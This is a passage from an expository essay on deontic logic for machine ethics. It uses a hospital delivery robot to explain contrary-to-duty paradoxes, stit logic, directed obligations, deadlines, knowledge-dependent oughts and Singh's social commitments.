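One defence of axiom D distinguishes issuing norms from describing them. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, attribute to Carlos Alchourrón and others the view that a logic of norms should rule out conflicting obligations, whereas a logic of statements about norms should allow them. Someone who orders a robot both to move and to stay still has given an incoherent order, but an observer can report that order without contradicting herself. Most of R's formulas are such reports, because they describe duties that come from Ana's request and the hospital's rules. On this view,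 axiom D is too strong for R, even if it suits a logic for issuing norms.

These difficulties matter to anyone trying to build such a machine. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) complain in the preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that writers on machine ethics seem to have overlooked deontic paradoxes and conflicting obligations.

### Obligations with conditions

Many logicians respond to Chisholm's paradox by introducing a *dyadic* obligation operator, which takes two sentences instead of one. O(*p*/*q*) means "given *q*, it ought to be that *p*". An unconditional obligation O*p* becomes O(*p*/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology.

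The usual interpretation ranks the possible worlds from better to worse, whereas SDL only divides them into ideal and non-ideal. O(*p*/*q*) is true when *p* is true in all the best worlds where *q* is true. For R, a suitable ranking from best to worst is:

1. The dose arrives on time and R sends no alert.
2. The dose arrives on time and R sends a false alarm.
3. The dose does not arrive on time and R sends an alert.
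4. The dose does not arrive on time and R sends no alert.

The delivery duty O(*d*/⊤) is true because the dose arrives on time in the best worlds overall. The false-alarm rule O(¬*a*/*d*) is true because R sends no alert in the best worlds where the dose arrives on time. The alert rule O(*a*/¬*d*) is true because R sends an alert in the best worlds where the dose does not arrive on time. All three are consistent with ¬*d*, and none of them follows from the others.

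Dyadic obligations also allow for changed circumstances. In SDL, *q* → O*p* implies (*q* ∧ *r*) → O*p* for any *r*, so R's duty to deliver the dose when Ana asks would remain even if R learned that the dose was contaminated. O(*p*/*q*) does not imply O(*p*/*q* ∧ *r*), because the best worlds where Ana asks for the dose may all be worlds where it is safe, and those worlds don't determine what R should do with a contaminated dose.

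R still needs to get from these conditional obligations to what it ought to do now. There are two ways of doing this, known as *factual detachment* and *deontic detachment*:

- Factual detachment infers O*p* from O(*p*/*q*) and *q*. Since R has not delivered on time, it ought to send an alert.
- Deontic detachment infers O*p* from O(*p*/*q*) and O*q*. Since R ought to deliver on time, it ought not to send an alert.

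Accepting both factual and deontic detachment without restriction brings back the opposed obligations O*a* and O¬*a*. The best-worlds interpretation supports only deontic detachment. R sends no alert in the best worlds overall, so O¬*a* is true and stays true after R has missed the deadline. The ranking represents the hospital's rules correctly but does not by itself give R the instruction to send the alert that the nurses now need.

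Defenders of factual detachment reply that an agent should act on its actual situation. But unrestricted factual detachment derives duties even from facts that the agent could still change. If R is going to waste the next half-hour, ¬*d* is already true at 21:30, so by this rule R ought to report a missed dose that it could still deliver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about a man who is going to kill his mother. It is hard to accept that his duty not to kill her is only an ideal, rather than an actual duty, just because he is going to break it.

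One compromise makes the answer depend on time. R uses deontic detachment while it can still deliver the dose, and factual detachment once it cannot. Until 21:52, its last chance to set off, R ought not to send an alert, and afterwards it ought to. This works well for R because the alert comes after the missed opportunity, but less well for Chisholm's man, who has to tell his neighbours *before* he goes. Even if he has decided not to go, he could still change his mind, as McNamara and Prakken point out.

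Another proposal uses two operators, one for what ideally ought to be and one for what actually ought to be. R ideally ought not to send an alert but actually ought to send one, and the two obligations don't contradict each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here and that the obligations just apply at different times. That objection is persuasive for a robot with deadlines.

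At 22:01 R should be able to derive that it ought to send the alert and also that it broke its promise to Ana. *Detachment in Normative Systems* (Parent and van der Torre, 2017) includes these two kinds of inference, called factual detachment and violation detection, among ten desirable properties for a method of reasoning about norms.

### Is the translation to blame?

Some philosophers argue that the paradoxes come from translating English sentences into the wrong formulas. The argument about "or" is one example, and a puzzle James Forrester published in 1984 is another. In the puzzle, Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her. It seems to follow that he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so by inheritance he ought to kill her.

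R could face a milder version. Suppose that if R delivers the dose late, it ought to deliver the dose less than ten minutes late. R does deliver late, so it ought to deliver less than ten minutes late. By inheritance, it ought to deliver late, which contradicts its promise to be on time.

One reply, inspired by the philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda, is to apply O to only part of the sentence. Smith's obligation concerns how gently he acts, given that he kills her, and R's concerns how long the delay is, given that there is one. The killing and the delay are circumstances in which the obligations apply, so nobody is obliged to bring them about. This explanation is convincing for both cases, but someone must decide which parts of a rule are circumstances before translating it.

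Chisholm's paradox can be diagnosed similarly. McNamara and Prakken describe an approach that attributes the redundant rules to the material conditional rather than to O. Ordinary speakers do not think that "if R delivers on time, it ought to send an alert" becomes true just because R is late. Replacing the material conditional with a different kind of conditional removes the redundancy, but the new logic must still give up one of the two kinds of detachment to stay consistent.

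The mistranslation defence therefore works better for Ross's paradox than for Chisholm's. SDL can express R's trolley and delivery duties in Ross's example, once readers stop taking "or" to offer a choice. But it has no satisfactory formula for the alert rule, so better translation is not enough there. According to the Stanford entry, nearly everyone now agrees that SDL cannot faithfully represent a contrary-to-duty obligation such as Chisholm's.

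### What SDL leaves out of a duty

SDL cannot fully express even R's simple promise to Ana. O*d* represents what R promised, that Mr Bell's dose arrives by 22:00, but not that the duty is R's. The formula would be the same if another robot had made the promise, or if it would merely be good for the dose to arrive.

Adding "R ought to" to the English reading of O does not solve this. Suppose the ward has a private cabinet that R should leave alone, and let *k* mean "the cabinet is locked". R ought neither to lock the cabinet nor to unlock it. The nearest formulas are O¬*k* and O*k*, which contradict each other. We need formulas that separate what R does from what happens to the cabinet. Stit logic, a logic of agency built on the operator "agent *i* sees to it that *p*", is designed to do this.

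SDL also cannot express that R owes a duty to Ana. In her abstract for the same 2023 proceedings, Réka Markovich says that deontic logics have traditionally dealt with impersonal obligations, while understanding rights requires pairs of agents. R owes it to Ana to make the delivery and to the hospital to keep the trolley locked, but the formulas O*d* and O*l* have the same form and don't show to whom each duty is owed.

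The deadline appears only in the English meaning of *d*. R cannot work out from the formula that the obligation began at 21:00, that 10 minutes are left, or that 21:52 is its last chance to leave. A programmer can put these times into separate sentence letters, but SDL has no rules connecting one time with another.

The simplest logic also omits the source of a duty. Pigozzi and van der Torre observe that traditional deontic logic represents obligations without explicitly representing the norms they come from. At 21:50 R has O*d* from an agreement and O*u* from its post. R cannot tell from the formulas that Ana may cancel only the first obligation.

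## How can a logic say who must act, for whom and by when?

The formula O*d* has no term for R, Ana or 22:00. Logicians have mostly added these one at a time, using stit logic for the agent, directed obligations for the counterparty, and temporal logics for the deadline. R's obligations may also depend on what it can do, which depends partly on what it knows.

### R's choice at 21:50

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed stit logic in 1988. In *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), van Berkel calls it arguably the most prevalent logic of agency that covers choice, time and obligation.

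A stit model is a tree of *moments*. Each moment has one past but may have several possible futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, representing one full course that events could take. An agent's *choice cells* at a moment are non-overlapping groups of the histories that pass through that moment. The agent can choose a cell but not a single history within it, because the rest depends on chance and on other agents.

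Suppose a porter, Sam, is also on the ward at 21:50. If he helps, he carries whichever item R leaves behind, or the urgent item if R carries nothing. There are then six histories:

| R's choice | Sam helps | Sam does not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry the dose | h1: both items on time | h2: only the dose on time |
| Carry the urgent item | h3: both items on time | h4: only the urgent item on time |
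| Wait | h5: only the urgent item on time | h6: neither on time |

Each row is one of R's choice cells and each column is one of Sam's. Stit logic requires every combination of the agents' simultaneous choices to be possible, so no box is empty. It also prevents an agent from choosing between histories before they separate. If two histories separate only at 21:55, R cannot choose between them at 21:50.

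The formula [R stit: *p*] means "R sees to it that *p*". It is true in a history when *p* is true in every history of the cell that R chooses there. In h1, R sees to it that the dose arrives on time, because the dose is also on time in h2. Both items arrive on time in h1, but R does not see to it that they both do, because the urgent item is late in h2.

Two further operators express what is settled and what is still possible. □*p* means that *p* is true in every history through the present moment, and ◇*p* means that *p* is true in at least one of them. Stit logicians usually write "R is able to see to it that *p*" as ◇[R stit: *p*]. In the example, ◇(*d* ∧ *u*) is true but ◇[R stit: *d* ∧ *u*] is false, because R and Sam together can get both items delivered but R alone cannot guarantee it.

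Stit logic also solves the problem of the private cabinet. R's duty to leave it alone becomes O¬[R stit: *k*] together with O¬[R stit: ¬*k*]. These are consistent, since somebody else may decide whether the cabinet is locked. On the definition above, however, R sees to everything that is already settled, including the locking of a cabinet that nobody can now unlock. The *deliberative* version of the operator avoids this by adding the condition ◇¬*p*.

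### What ought to be and what R ought to do

The easiest way to assign the duty to R is to put a stit formula inside the old operator O. O[R stit: *d*] means "it ought to be that R sees to it that *d*". To interpret O, logicians give each history a value and count O*p* as true when *p* is true in all the best histories.

This already separates good outcomes from outcomes an agent can guarantee. In an example from Ruhr University Bochum's course page *Session 10*, Albert wants to win a medal. If he does his best, the result is worth 8 if he wins and 5 if he does not, while an adequate effort gives 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins in the best history. But it is not the case that he ought to see to it that he wins, because he cannot guarantee that. It ought to be that he sees to it that he does his best.

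The philosopher John Horty showed that the formula still fails as an account of what an agent ought to do. In his example, an agent can keep its 5 euros or stake them on a gamble that leaves it with either 10 euros or nothing. In the best history, the agent gambles and ends with 10 euros, so according to the formula it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles. Yet hardly anyone would tell the agent it ought to gamble. The agent can choose to gamble but not to win, and the formula takes no account of the history in which it loses everything.

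Horty's solution, described in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, comes from decision theory. One action *dominates* another if its result is at least as good in every circumstance. It *strictly dominates* the other if the other does not also dominate it. An action is *optimal* if no other action strictly dominates it. The new formula ⊙[R stit: *p*], "R ought to see to it that *p*", is true when *p* holds in every history of every optimal action.

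Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, because the agent might win or lose the gamble. Both actions are optimal, so the agent is obliged neither to gamble nor to refrain.

The same method works for R. Suppose each item that arrives on time is worth one point. Carrying the dose gives 2 points if Sam helps and 1 if he does not, and carrying the urgent item gives the same. Waiting gives 1 or 0 in the same two cases, so carrying either item strictly dominates waiting. R therefore ought to see to it that at least one item arrives on time. It is not obliged to deliver either item in particular, since each is late in some history of an optimal action.

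### Whom R owes

A *directed obligation* specifies the party to whom the bearer owes it. R's promise can be written O(R, Ana): [R stit: *d*], meaning "R owes it to Ana to see to it that the dose arrives by 22:00". The trolley duty has the same form, with the hospital in Ana's place.

Most logicians who work on directed obligations rely on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who complained that lawyers used "right" for several different things. He replaced the word with pairs of positions, so that whenever one party has the first, another has the second. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) divides these positions into two families: claims and privileges, which concern what people must or need not do, and powers and immunities, which concern who can change this.

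| Position | Paired with | On the ward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Duty | Ana has a claim that R deliver the dose, and R has a duty to her to deliver it |
| Privilege | No-claim | R may take the lift, and Ana has no claim that it take the stairs |
| Power | Liability | Ana can release R from its promise, and R is open to being released |
| Immunity | Disability | The hospital keeps its claim to a locked trolley, because Ana is unable to cancel it |

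A duty and its matching claim are the same relationship described from opposite sides. *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) treats a privilege as a directed version of deontic logic's ordinary permission, so R has a privilege towards Ana when she has no claim that it do otherwise. "Liability" in this scheme means only that somebody else can change one's position, which is different from Hart's liability-responsibility. The change may be welcome, as it would be for R at 21:50.

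The power in the third row corresponds to the last entry in R's record of its duties, which lists who may change or cancel each duty.

*Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) names two competing theories of who the counterparty is, the *benefit theory* and the *claimant theory*. On the benefit theory, R owes the dose to whoever it is meant to benefit, Mr Bell. On the claimant theory, R owes it to whoever can demand or waive it, Ana.

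Each theory has trouble with some cases. The benefit theory needs a way to pick out the intended beneficiary, because Mr Bell's family and the nurse on the next shift also benefit if he gets his medicine, and it would be odd for R to owe the delivery to all of them. The claimant theory gives one clear answer for a promise, but an unconscious patient can neither demand care nor waive it, and most people think that a hospital owes it to him anyway. Defenders of the claimant theory can say that a relative or guardian demands or waives care for him, but that makes the relative or guardian the counterparty, when the hospital seems to owe the care to the patient.

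*Anchoring Distributed Agency* points out that the body responsible for enforcing a duty may differ from both the person with the right and the person with the duty. A programmer can therefore store the beneficiary, the person who may waive the duty and the person who checks performance as separate entries. The earlier table of R's duties followed the claimant theory by listing Ana as the counterparty. That was enough to decide who could change the deadline, but R would also need Mr Bell's name to know who suffers if the dose is late.

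### Deadlines and standing conditions

Computer scientists call R's dose duty an *achievement obligation*, because the dose has to arrive once, at any moment before the deadline. They call its trolley duty a *maintenance obligation*, because the trolley has to be locked at every moment when it is unattended.

*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (2021) represents an obligation by its type and three formulas, the requirement, the trigger and the deadline. R's two duties fit this pattern as follows:

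| Part | Dose | Trolley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Achievement | Maintenance |
| Requirement | Mr Bell's dose is on the ward | The trolley is locked |
| Trigger | R accepts Ana's request | Staff leave the trolley unattended |
| Deadline | It is 22:00 | Someone attends the trolley again |

R satisfies the achievement obligation if, whenever the trigger holds, the requirement holds at that moment or later, with no deadline moment coming first. A dose that arrives at exactly 22:00 is therefore on time. For the maintenance obligation, the requirement must hold at every moment while the obligation is in force. If the trolley is unlocked for ten seconds at 21:15, R violates its duty, and locking the trolley afterwards does not undo the violation.

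*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) considers writing the two types in temporal logic, where G*p* means "*p* holds at every moment from now on" and F*p* means "*p* holds at some moment, now or later". The trolley duty becomes G(unattended → locked). For the dose, F(the dose is on the ward) is too weak, because it is true even if the dose arrives next week. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes an operator that includes the deadline, O(*p* ≤ *q*), meaning that *p* ought to hold before *q* or at the same time. The O is still useful here because without it the formula would be a prediction that the dose will arrive, and R's failure would make that prediction false rather than violate a duty.

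*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) adds obligations that are in force at only a single point, and notes that maintenance obligations often amount to prohibitions. R's trolley duty, for example, forbids leaving an unattended trolley unlocked. The paper also distinguishes *preemptive* achievement obligations, which an agent can fulfil before they come into force, from non-preemptive ones, which it can't. If R had already brought Mr Bell's dose at 20:50, it would not need to make a second trip under a preemptive duty. A duty to check his temperature after the dose should not be preemptive.

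Recording start times and deadlines also lets a program track the state of each duty. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) counts an obligation as active between its start and its deadline, and as violated if the deadline has passed without the required action. An obligation with no deadline is never violated. This rule is reasonable for an errand that R may run at any time, although it lets R put the errand off forever. The rule would be wrong for the trolley duty, which has no fixed end time and which R can violate at any moment.

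*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) defines a timed obligation through its violation. An agent ought to do something before a deadline when three conditions hold: the deadline will come, the agent will violate the norm at the deadline if it has not acted, and there will be no new violation of that norm earlier. The last condition causes a problem for repeated duties such as monthly rent. Under this definition, a tenant who might still miss May's payment does not yet have an obligation to pay June's, although the lease covers both months.

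Combining stit logic with time makes it possible to express the last moment at which R can leave and the dose still arrive on time. The formula ◇[R stit: *d*] is true up to 21:52, because one of R's choices guarantees that the dose arrives on time, and false after that. Logicians had long interpreted stit formulas over branching time without giving a full set of rules for reasoning about time and obligation together. Van Berkel claims the first such system that is *sound* (it proves only valid formulas) and *complete* (it proves all of them). *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) continues this work for time that advances in separate steps.

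### Obligations that depend on what R knows

Horty's gambler did not know whether it would win, because the outcome was not yet settled. An agent can also be ignorant of something already settled. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss three of Horty's puzzles about this kind of ignorance. In each, somebody has placed a coin on a table and hidden it, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 euros and a wrong one pays nothing, while the reward for refraining differs between the puzzles.

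| Agent's action | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrain, first puzzle | 5 | 5 |
| Refrain, second puzzle | 10 | 10 |
| Refrain, third puzzle | 0 | 0 |

Horty's ought gives strange results in all three puzzles. In the first, betting on the side the coin shows is the only optimal action. The agent therefore ought to gamble whichever side that is, and it can work this out, so it knows that it ought to gamble. Yet the payoffs are the same as in the original gambling case, where it had no such obligation. In the second, the agent has no obligation to refrain, because a correct bet also pays 10 euros and so refraining is not the only optimal action. Yet it seems clear that the agent ought to refrain, since refraining pays 10 euros for certain. In the third, the agent knows that it ought to win but does not know how.

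*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) dealt with such cases by adding types of action. It treats "betting on heads" as one type that an agent can perform whether the coin shows heads or tails, with different results. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that this solves the puzzles but object to its technical drawbacks. In particular, the formal language needs an infinite list of axioms to express one of its conditions on the models.

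Their alternative, first sketched in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018), separates two kinds of ought. The *objective* ought is Horty's. For the *subjective* ought, the agent compares its actions across all the situations it cannot tell apart, and one action dominates another only if it does at least as well in every situation.

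In the first puzzle, no action subjectively dominates any other, so the agent has no subjective obligation to gamble. In the second, refraining dominates both bets, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain. In the third, both bets dominate refraining but neither guarantees a win, so the agent subjectively ought to bet one way or the other, while its obligation to win is only objective. In this logic, an agent always knows its subjective obligations and can knowingly fulfil them.

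Subjective oughts can still be too weak. Suppose R finds two unlabelled boxes in the pharmacy and only one holds Mr Bell's dose. Bringing the right box is worth 10, bringing the wrong one is worth −100, and phoning the pharmacist first, which makes R late, is worth 5. R objectively ought to take the right box but cannot tell which one that is. Phoning does not subjectively dominate taking a box, because a lucky guess would be slightly better. So R has no subjective obligation to phone, even though guessing risks giving Mr Bell the wrong medicine.

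Probabilities solve this problem. If each box is equally likely to be the right one, taking either has an expected value of −45, while phoning is worth 5. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add obligations based on expected utility given the agent's beliefs, and on their account R ought to phone.

In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) later used all three oughts in a theory of blame and praise. They distinguish causing an outcome, causing it knowingly and causing it intentionally, and give each an active and a passive form. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it happened and the agent did not prevent it. If R had all three kinds of obligation to deliver the dose and failed, it would deserve the least blame if it neither knew it was failing nor intended to, more if it knew but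 did not intend to, and the most if it both knew and intended to.

This is mainly an account of retrospective responsibility, which Ramírez Abarca (2023) also analyses in *Logics of Responsibility*. The oughts are still useful prospectively, because an agent can evaluate them before it acts.

### Which "can" does "ought" imply?

Many philosophers hold that an agent ought to do only what it can do. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026), written for a 2020 conference, distinguishes ten versions of this principle. It starts from a weaker kind of agent-relative obligation, "it ought to be the case for R that *p*", which need not refer to any choice of R's. Each version adds a condition that must hold whenever R has such an obligation.

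| Ought implies … | If it ought to be the case for R that *p*, then … |
| --- | --- |
| Logical possibility | it is not also true that it ought to be the case for R that ¬*p* |
| Actual possibility | ◇*p* |
| Ability | ◇[R stit: *p*] |
| Violability | ◇¬*p* |
| Refrainability | ◇[R stit: ¬[R stit: *p*]] |
| Opportunity | ◇*p* ∧ ◇¬*p* |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[R stit: *p*] ∧ ◇*p* ∧ ◇¬*p* |
| Control | ◇[R stit: *p*] ∧ ◇[R stit: ¬*p*] |
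| Normative possibility | it ought to be the case for R that ◇*p* |
| Normative ability | it ought to be the case for R that ◇[R stit: *p*] |

The choice between them affects R's duties at 21:50. An obligation that both items arrive on time passes the test of actual possibility, because Sam may help, but fails the test of ability, because R cannot guarantee both. The control version seems too strict. R can see to it that the urgent item arrives, but it cannot see to it that the item does *not* arrive, since Sam may carry it whenever R does not. On that version, R would therefore lose its duty to deliver the urgent item.

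To compare the versions, van Berkel and Lyon replace Horty's values with a set of ideal worlds for each agent, which need not be reachable from the present moment. They then consider four optional conditions, such as requiring the ideal worlds to be reachable. Including or omitting each condition gives sixteen logical systems, and they provide sound and complete proof rules for all of them. This lets them identify the weakest system in which each version of the principle is a theorem.

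The ability version implies the logical and actual possibility versions. Horty's original theory includes the ability version because it derives obligations from optimal actions, which are always available. Normative ability is independent of all three. One way to show this is to search for a proof and turn the failed attempt into a counterexample. In the resulting counterexample, *p* is true in every ideal world, but in one of these worlds the agent's only choice leaves open a further world where *p* is false, so even there the agent cannot guarantee *p*.

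The ability version creates two difficulties for R. First, like SDL, these systems combine R's two obligations into a single obligation that both items arrive on time, which R cannot guarantee. At 21:50 R therefore cannot have both duties, although nobody has cancelled either. Second, at 21:52 R can no longer deliver the dose on time, so the obligation to deliver it disappears, which means R could escape any duty by waiting until it was too late.

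A programmer can answer the second difficulty by keeping a record of the violation after the obligation has ended. To answer the first, which is harder, she has to give up the ability version, prevent R from combining separate obligations, or accept that one of the obligations has lapsed. Giving up the ability version has some appeal for duties that come from agreements, since people sometimes promise two others more than they can deliver, and both then have grounds for complaint.

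### Duties from sources and duties from values

Horty derives what an agent ought to do from the values of histories, so an agreement creates no obligation unless it changes those values. When each item was worth one point, R had to deliver at least one of them, but not Mr Bell's dose in particular. If R then carries the urgent item and the dose is late, Ana has a complaint, because R promised to deliver the dose. But R is not to blame under Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's theory, because none of the three oughts required R to deliver it.

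*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) presents Deontic Action Model Logic, the most recent logic of this kind. In this logic, an agent ought to perform an action under a condition φ if φ is true after the action and no alternative has a higher expected value. The agent calculates expected value by averaging over all the worlds it considers possible.

Cignarale's first example is a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. The expected number saved is five for blocking either shaft and nine for blocking neither. The agent therefore ought to block neither, even though this is certainly not the best action, and Horty's objective ought cannot give this answer.

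In his second example, Alice has to choose a drug for a hospital patient. The first drug works almost every time, except in patients with a certain allergy, for whom it never works. The second works 40% of the time with or without the allergy. The patient is allergic, but only Alice's colleague Bethany knows it. Alice's expected values are 50 for the first drug and 40 for the second, so on her information she ought to give the first, which will fail. If she knew about the allergy, the second drug would be the one she ought to give. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell her.

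This result is attractive because nobody had to write a rule about sharing information. But it depends on an average that gives every possibility equal weight. Alice gets 50 because she assumes the allergy is as likely as not, and Cignarale leaves probabilities to future work. Ties are also awkward. In Horty's gambling case, both actions have an expected value of 5, so by this definition the agent ought to gamble and also ought to keep its money.

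Bethany's duty doesn't come from her job or from anything she has agreed to, so the derivation would be the same for a visitor who knew about the allergy. That may be right for a duty to prevent harm, which everyone has, but it doesn't explain why the hospital can discipline Bethany, but not the visitor, for staying silent.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) applies the approach to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. An agent has an obligation if following the best policy would bring about the required result, and it meets the obligation if it acts optimally. The paper aims to use such obligations to guide learning. But the obligations depend on the rewards, so an engineer who adjusts the rewards may add or remove duties without intending to.

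A defender of values could reply that promises have value too, but adding that value does not capture all of R's duties. Suppose the programmer gives the dose two points instead of one because R promised it. Carrying the dose now dominates carrying the urgent item, so R ought to deliver the dose. But R's obligations no longer include the role duty to deliver the urgent item, so R has no reason to apologise to the doctor or look for Sam. The extra point also does not specify who may release R.

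Value-based logics do have an advantage when an agent is uncertain. R can use expected values to decide whether to guess between two unlabelled boxes, but it can't decide this from a list of duties. The two approaches can be combined, because stit logic does not require values. In van Berkel and Lyon's version, a programmer can use R's agreements and post to determine which worlds are ideal, and use values only to choose among the actions that R's duties leave open. If Ana then releases R from its promise, the program removes one obligation from the list, and nobody has to work out new values for six histories.

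## How can an agreement be written as a change in an agent's duties?

At 20:59 R has no duty to bring Mr Bell's dose. By 21:00 it has accepted Ana's request and has that duty. A list of formulas can describe R's duties at either time, but it doesn't explain how they changed. R needs to work out what its acceptance added, what a delivery removes and what happens if Ana changes her mind. Computer scientists therefore treat an agreement as an event that changes which obligations hold.

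### Commitments as records

In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) proposed recording each duty that one agent owes another as a *social commitment*. The record contains a *debtor*, who must bring about a result, and a *creditor*, to whom the debtor owes it. It also contains a *context group*, the organisation whose rules apply and which settles disputes between the two. In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh later added a condition under which the debtor must act. For example, a researcher who borrows an instrument may commit to returning it within an hour if the owner asks for it.

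The hospital is the context group for every duty on the ward, so four places are enough here:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

R's promise is C(R, Ana, ⊤, *d*), where *d* again means that Mr Bell's dose arrives by 22:00 and the tautology ⊤ makes the promise unconditional.

The result is a state of affairs, so R can choose how to bring it about. Whether R has succeeded depends on where the dose is, not on what R or Ana believes. If the hospital also wants Ana to know that the dose has arrived, it has to include her knowing this in the result.

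Six operations create, change or end a commitment. In the 1999 version they work like this:

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it | On the ward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Create | The commitment comes into force | The debtor | R accepts Ana's request |
| Discharge | The commitment ends in success | The debtor, by bringing about the result | R delivers the dose |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, if the group's policy allows it | R tells Ana that it will not come |
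| Release | The debtor no longer has to act | The creditor or the context group | Ana tells R that she no longer needs the dose |
| Delegate | A new debtor replaces the old one | The new debtor or the context group | Sam, the porter, takes over the delivery |
| Assign | A new creditor replaces the old one | The creditor, if authorised, or the context group | Ana hands over to the next nurse |

Agents can perform most of these operations just by speaking. R creates a commitment by saying that it will bring the dose, but it cannot discharge that commitment by saying that the dose has arrived.

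R's acceptance may follow a general rule, which Singh calls a *social policy*. His example is an altruistic agent that creates a commitment whenever somebody makes a request. If R has no commitment to keep this policy, nobody can complain when R drops it. But the hospital could require R to accept requests from staff. R would then have a commitment to the hospital to create a commitment to any nurse who makes a request.

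### R's promise from beginning to end

R creates the commitment at 21:00, and it is still in force at 21:50, when the doctor calls for the urgent item. R tells Ana that it cannot make both deliveries on time. Suppose Ana has just learned that Mr Bell no longer needs the medicine. She releases R from the commitment, which ends without being kept or broken, and R sets off with the urgent item.

Alternatively, Ana might still want the dose but accept it at 22:10. None of the six operations changes a deadline, so Ana releases R from the old commitment and R creates a new one with the later time. The program should perform both operations in a single step, so that R is never without a duty to bring the dose.

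In the later version, Singh determines a commitment's final state by checking whether its condition and its result hold when it ends. If the condition holds and the result does not, the commitment counts as violated. But a release also ends a commitment, so if these rules are taken literally, R counts as having broken its promise when Ana releases it at 21:50. A program can avoid this by storing which operation ended the commitment.

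Researchers also disagree about when a commitment begins. In Cristiano Castelfranchi's earlier account, a commitment requires that the creditor wants the result and that both parties know this. Singh objects that he is committed as soon as he posts a letter offering a student a research assistantship, although she hasn't read it and may decline. If the letter gets lost, he may avoid being held to the commitment, but only because nobody else knows about it. Anyone who found the letter could prove that the commitment had existed.

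On Singh's view, R has its duty as soon as it sends its acceptance, even if the hospital's network loses the message. This rule is convenient for a program, which cannot check what Ana believes. But it fits badly with Scanlon's Principle F, because R has not given Ana any expectation for it to disappoint.

### Commitments and directed obligations

Singh defines a claim, in Hohfeld's sense, as a commitment seen from the creditor's side. R therefore owes *d* to Ana under both the commitment C(R, Ana, ⊤, *d*) and the directed obligation O(R, Ana): [R stit: *d*]. If Sam brings the dose without anyone asking him, he satisfies the commitment, which requires only that the dose arrive, but not the obligation, which requires R to see to it that the dose arrives.

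A commitment also has a name, so other commitments can refer to it. The hospital could commit to Ana that a human porter will bring the dose if R violates its commitment.

The most important difference is that the debtor can sometimes cancel a commitment. R cannot end a directed obligation to Ana by deciding to withdraw. Singh treats commitments as revocable in general, because agents need some autonomy, and considers the terms for revoking them as important as the terms for satisfying them. A group's policy may forbid cancellation, allow it at will or allow it only under certain conditions.

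If R could cancel at will, its promise would be of little use to Ana. If R cannot cancel, its commitment is closer to an ordinary promise, which only Ana could waive. The hospital might prefer to compromise by letting R cancel until 21:30, while somebody else still has time to fetch the dose. That agreement is weaker than a promise, so Ana should know about the policy before she relies on R. In the later version, a debtor who cancels may still count as violating the commitment.

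Singh analyses "ought" as a commitment that the debtor can never cancel and whose creditor is the context group. R's trolley duty has this form, with the hospital as both creditor and context group. R can neither cancel nor delegate the duty, but the hospital can release R from it.

### Which duties survive an action?

Singh's 1999 definitions leave out time, so a program needs a further rule to work out which commitments are still in force after each action. Suppose R accepts Ana's request at 21:00 and drives to its charging station at 21:05. A programmer has specified that driving there puts R at the station. R cannot infer from this that it still owes Ana the dose, or even that the trolley is still locked.

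This is the *frame problem*, the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged fact. If a robot has 50 actions and its program keeps track of 200 facts, listing the facts each action leaves unchanged could take up to 10,000 statements.

Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 for the *situation calculus*, a logical language in which a situation is a sequence of actions. The term do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from performing action *a* in situation *s*. Each changeable fact F gets one axiom:

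F(do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*a*, *s*) ∨ (F(*s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*a*, *s*))

Here γ⁺ is the condition under which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ is the condition under which it makes F false. The axiom means that F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false. For example, driving to the charging station does not unlock the trolley, so a trolley that was locked before the drive is still locked after it.

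*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) extends this solution to actions that create obligations for whoever performs them. In the paper's example, an agent who unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again. Locking the door ends that obligation and creates another, to notify a manager. Notifying the manager ends the second obligation.

They use the ideal worlds of standard deontic logic, with situations in place of worlds. A sentence is obligatory in a situation *s* if it is true in every situation that is ideal relative to *s*. An axiom then describes how each kind of action changes the set of ideal situations:

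- An ordinary action, such as walking to the door, adds itself to every ideal situation and leaves existing obligations in place.
- An obligation-producing action leaves only ideal situations in which the required fact holds.
- An action that fulfils an obligation leaves only ideal situations in which the fact no longer holds, so the fact stops being obligatory.

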